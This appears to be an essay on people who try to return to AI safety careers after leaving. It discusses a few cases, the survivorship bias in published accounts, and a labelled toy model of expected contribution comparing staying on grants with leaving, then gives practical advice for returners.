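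Robert's alarm would not have been enough without a contact. While writing the February question, Robert had reported a bug on LessWrong, which led to a short conversation with a team member about remote work and how Lightcone hired. Robert wrote to that person in April. Lightcone also needed the web engineering skills Robert had practised for years.

Growth in the field better explains Möhn's return, since the lack of remote jobs had been one of the obstacles in 2020. Möhn's profile still lists Kagoshima, in southern Japan, so the Ashgro job is presumably remote. Ashgro also depends on many small AI safety projects needing an administrator, and the growth in funding has produced more of them. But Möhn had already said in the 2020 post that operations work was enjoyable, so the job suited Möhn better than research had.

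A software salary gave the commenter security and, by their own account, confidence. They had also kept up with the field throughout by reading its blogs. Nobody hired them, so growth in hiring can't explain their return.

None of these three people describes living on savings while retraining, as many newcomers do. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes spending six months on volunteer projects for two AI safety organisations while earning a living from commercial web design. Afterwards, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract. A commenter on that post worries that the field selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty, and mentions a mentor who was leaving because of family obligations and the need for an income. Returners who already have the skills an employer wants can avoid much of this by applying while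 they are still in their outside job.

All three people kept some link with the field, which is the closest thing to a common cause, but three people are far too few to show that staying in touch makes a return more likely. Stories like theirs are also easier to find, because people who stay in touch are the ones who post on these forums.

### The returns nobody hears about

People who successfully return to AI safety are more visible than those who try and fail, because they have a new job to announce and their employers may publish a biography. Someone who sends twenty applications while working in software and gets no interviews will probably stop applying without announcing it.

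Published accounts can be misleading about how often attempts to return succeed. Suppose 40 former trainees try to return and 10 succeed. If five of those 10 write about the experience but only one of the other 30 does, a reader will find six accounts, five of them successes. The success rate will appear to be 83%, when it is actually 25%.

The Canadian developer who retrained for AI policy published a rare account of failing to enter the field. This was a first attempt rather than a return, but the developer got no interviews despite having the technical skills, contacts and alarm about AI that seemed to help others come back.

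*An AI safety career switch postmortem* advises anyone considering such a career switch to find a good survey of people who have tried it and to base the decision on "a meaningful sample size". No such survey of people who have returned to AI safety seems to exist. The interview study comes closest for newcomers, and seven of its 18 candidates felt they could no longer keep investing in the career change.

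Many people might want to return to AI safety. In 2020, another commenter on *I'm leaving AI alignment* was interviewing people early in their safety careers. They made what they called a wild guess that most people in rmoehn's position would quit after a few years unless they got better support. If that was even half right, the few known returners come from a much larger group of people who left, most of whom either never tried to come back or never wrote about it.

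### Two years away, or two more years of grants?

Another commenter on rmoehn's post thought that most people would have nearly the same overall impact whether they joined a safety team straight from university or first spent a year or two as a machine-learning engineer elsewhere. This assumes that they do eventually join a safety team. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much that assumption matters.

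A year of work by a junior researcher in a secure job counts as 1 here. A trainee who stays in the field on short grants contributes 0.5 a year on average, after allowing for unpaid months, time spent on applications and the risk that the grants stop. If the work matters for the next T years, staying adds 0.5 × T.

The trainee could instead spend two years in an engineering job, contributing nothing. If they then return, which has probability p, they are a better engineer and contribute 1.25 a year for the remaining T − 2 years. Their expected contribution if they leave is therefore p × 1.25 × (T − 2).

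| Years in which the work matters | Stay on grants | Leave, 30% chance of return | Leave, 60% chance | Leave, 90% chance | Chance of return needed to match staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.13 | Leaving can't match it |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 67% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 50% |

If the work matters for only three years, leaving is worse even for someone who is certain to return. Over ten years, the stronger contribution can make up for the two years away, but the trainee still needs an even chance of getting back in. If the work matters for five years and finding a safety job adds a third year away, leaving at best equals staying, and only if the return is certain.

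The value of T may depend on the kind of work. Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other jobs. If they are right, a researcher has more reason to stay than someone who runs programmes or organisations.

The result depends most on what the trainee would achieve by staying. rmoehn had funding for nine months in about four years, about a fifth of the time. For someone who expects to contribute only 0.2 a year on grants, leaving is as good as staying if the chance of return over five years is 27%.

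At the other extreme, *How I made my career choices* describes about a year and a half of testing different roles. Its author went from a PhD in AI safety to MATS and its extension, then briefly led an independent research group, worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and joined the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. The author found the process bumpy but very valuable for working out what they enjoyed. A trainee who can move between posts like this might contribute 0.9 a year, and staying would then be better than leaving over five years, even if a return is guaranteed.

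Donations make little difference here. At the values used earlier for earning to give, giving 20% of a $100,000 salary for two years would add about 0.1 in total, too little to change which option is better anywhere in the table. The trainee's own finances and health could easily matter more, since someone who can't pay the rent on grants can't stay.

Nobody has measured p, and published cases can't be used to estimate it because they leave out most failures. A trainee can get a rough estimate by asking two or three hiring managers whether they would interview someone with the record the trainee expects to have in two years. If all of them hesitate, an estimate of 60% is probably too high.

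### What someone hoping to return could do

These cases suggest that small, useful contributions help more than general networking. Robert reported a bug and Möhn helped a training programme with its applications. Both tasks gave people in the field some direct experience of working with them, and neither required going back to research. An engineer could fix a problem in an open-source tool that safety researchers use, and a teacher could help run an introductory course for one term.

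It also makes sense to look for jobs that use skills from the outside career. Robert and Möhn got engineering and operations jobs, and a former research fellow who searches only for research posts would miss both kinds. Ben West, who hires generalists, commented on Marais's post that applicants should "clearly demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for". A software engineer might show a working tool, and an operations manager might describe how they sped up hiring at their company.

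Asking someone at the organisation directly can save months. Robert first asked whether the LessWrong team member would chat about the interview process, then visited the office during a trip he had already planned. He started work three months after that first message. The process can also take eight months, so a returner would be wise to keep their outside job until they have an offer, save some holiday for an on-site trial and check their notice period.

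Location can rule out a return even for someone with the right skills. Robert could take the job only after deciding to leave Los Angeles, and Möhn seems to have found one that didn't require leaving Japan. Someone who can't move should ask about remote work before spending a weekend on a work test. They could also offer a short paid project first, as another commenter on Marais's post suggests, so the employer can judge their work without committing to a permanent hire.

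Someone trying to return to AI safety needs a point at which to stop or try something else. Those with a steady outside job can be patient, for example by making five well-chosen applications a year and asking for feedback each time. If they get no interviews in two years, they could try a different kind of role or put the effort into donating well.
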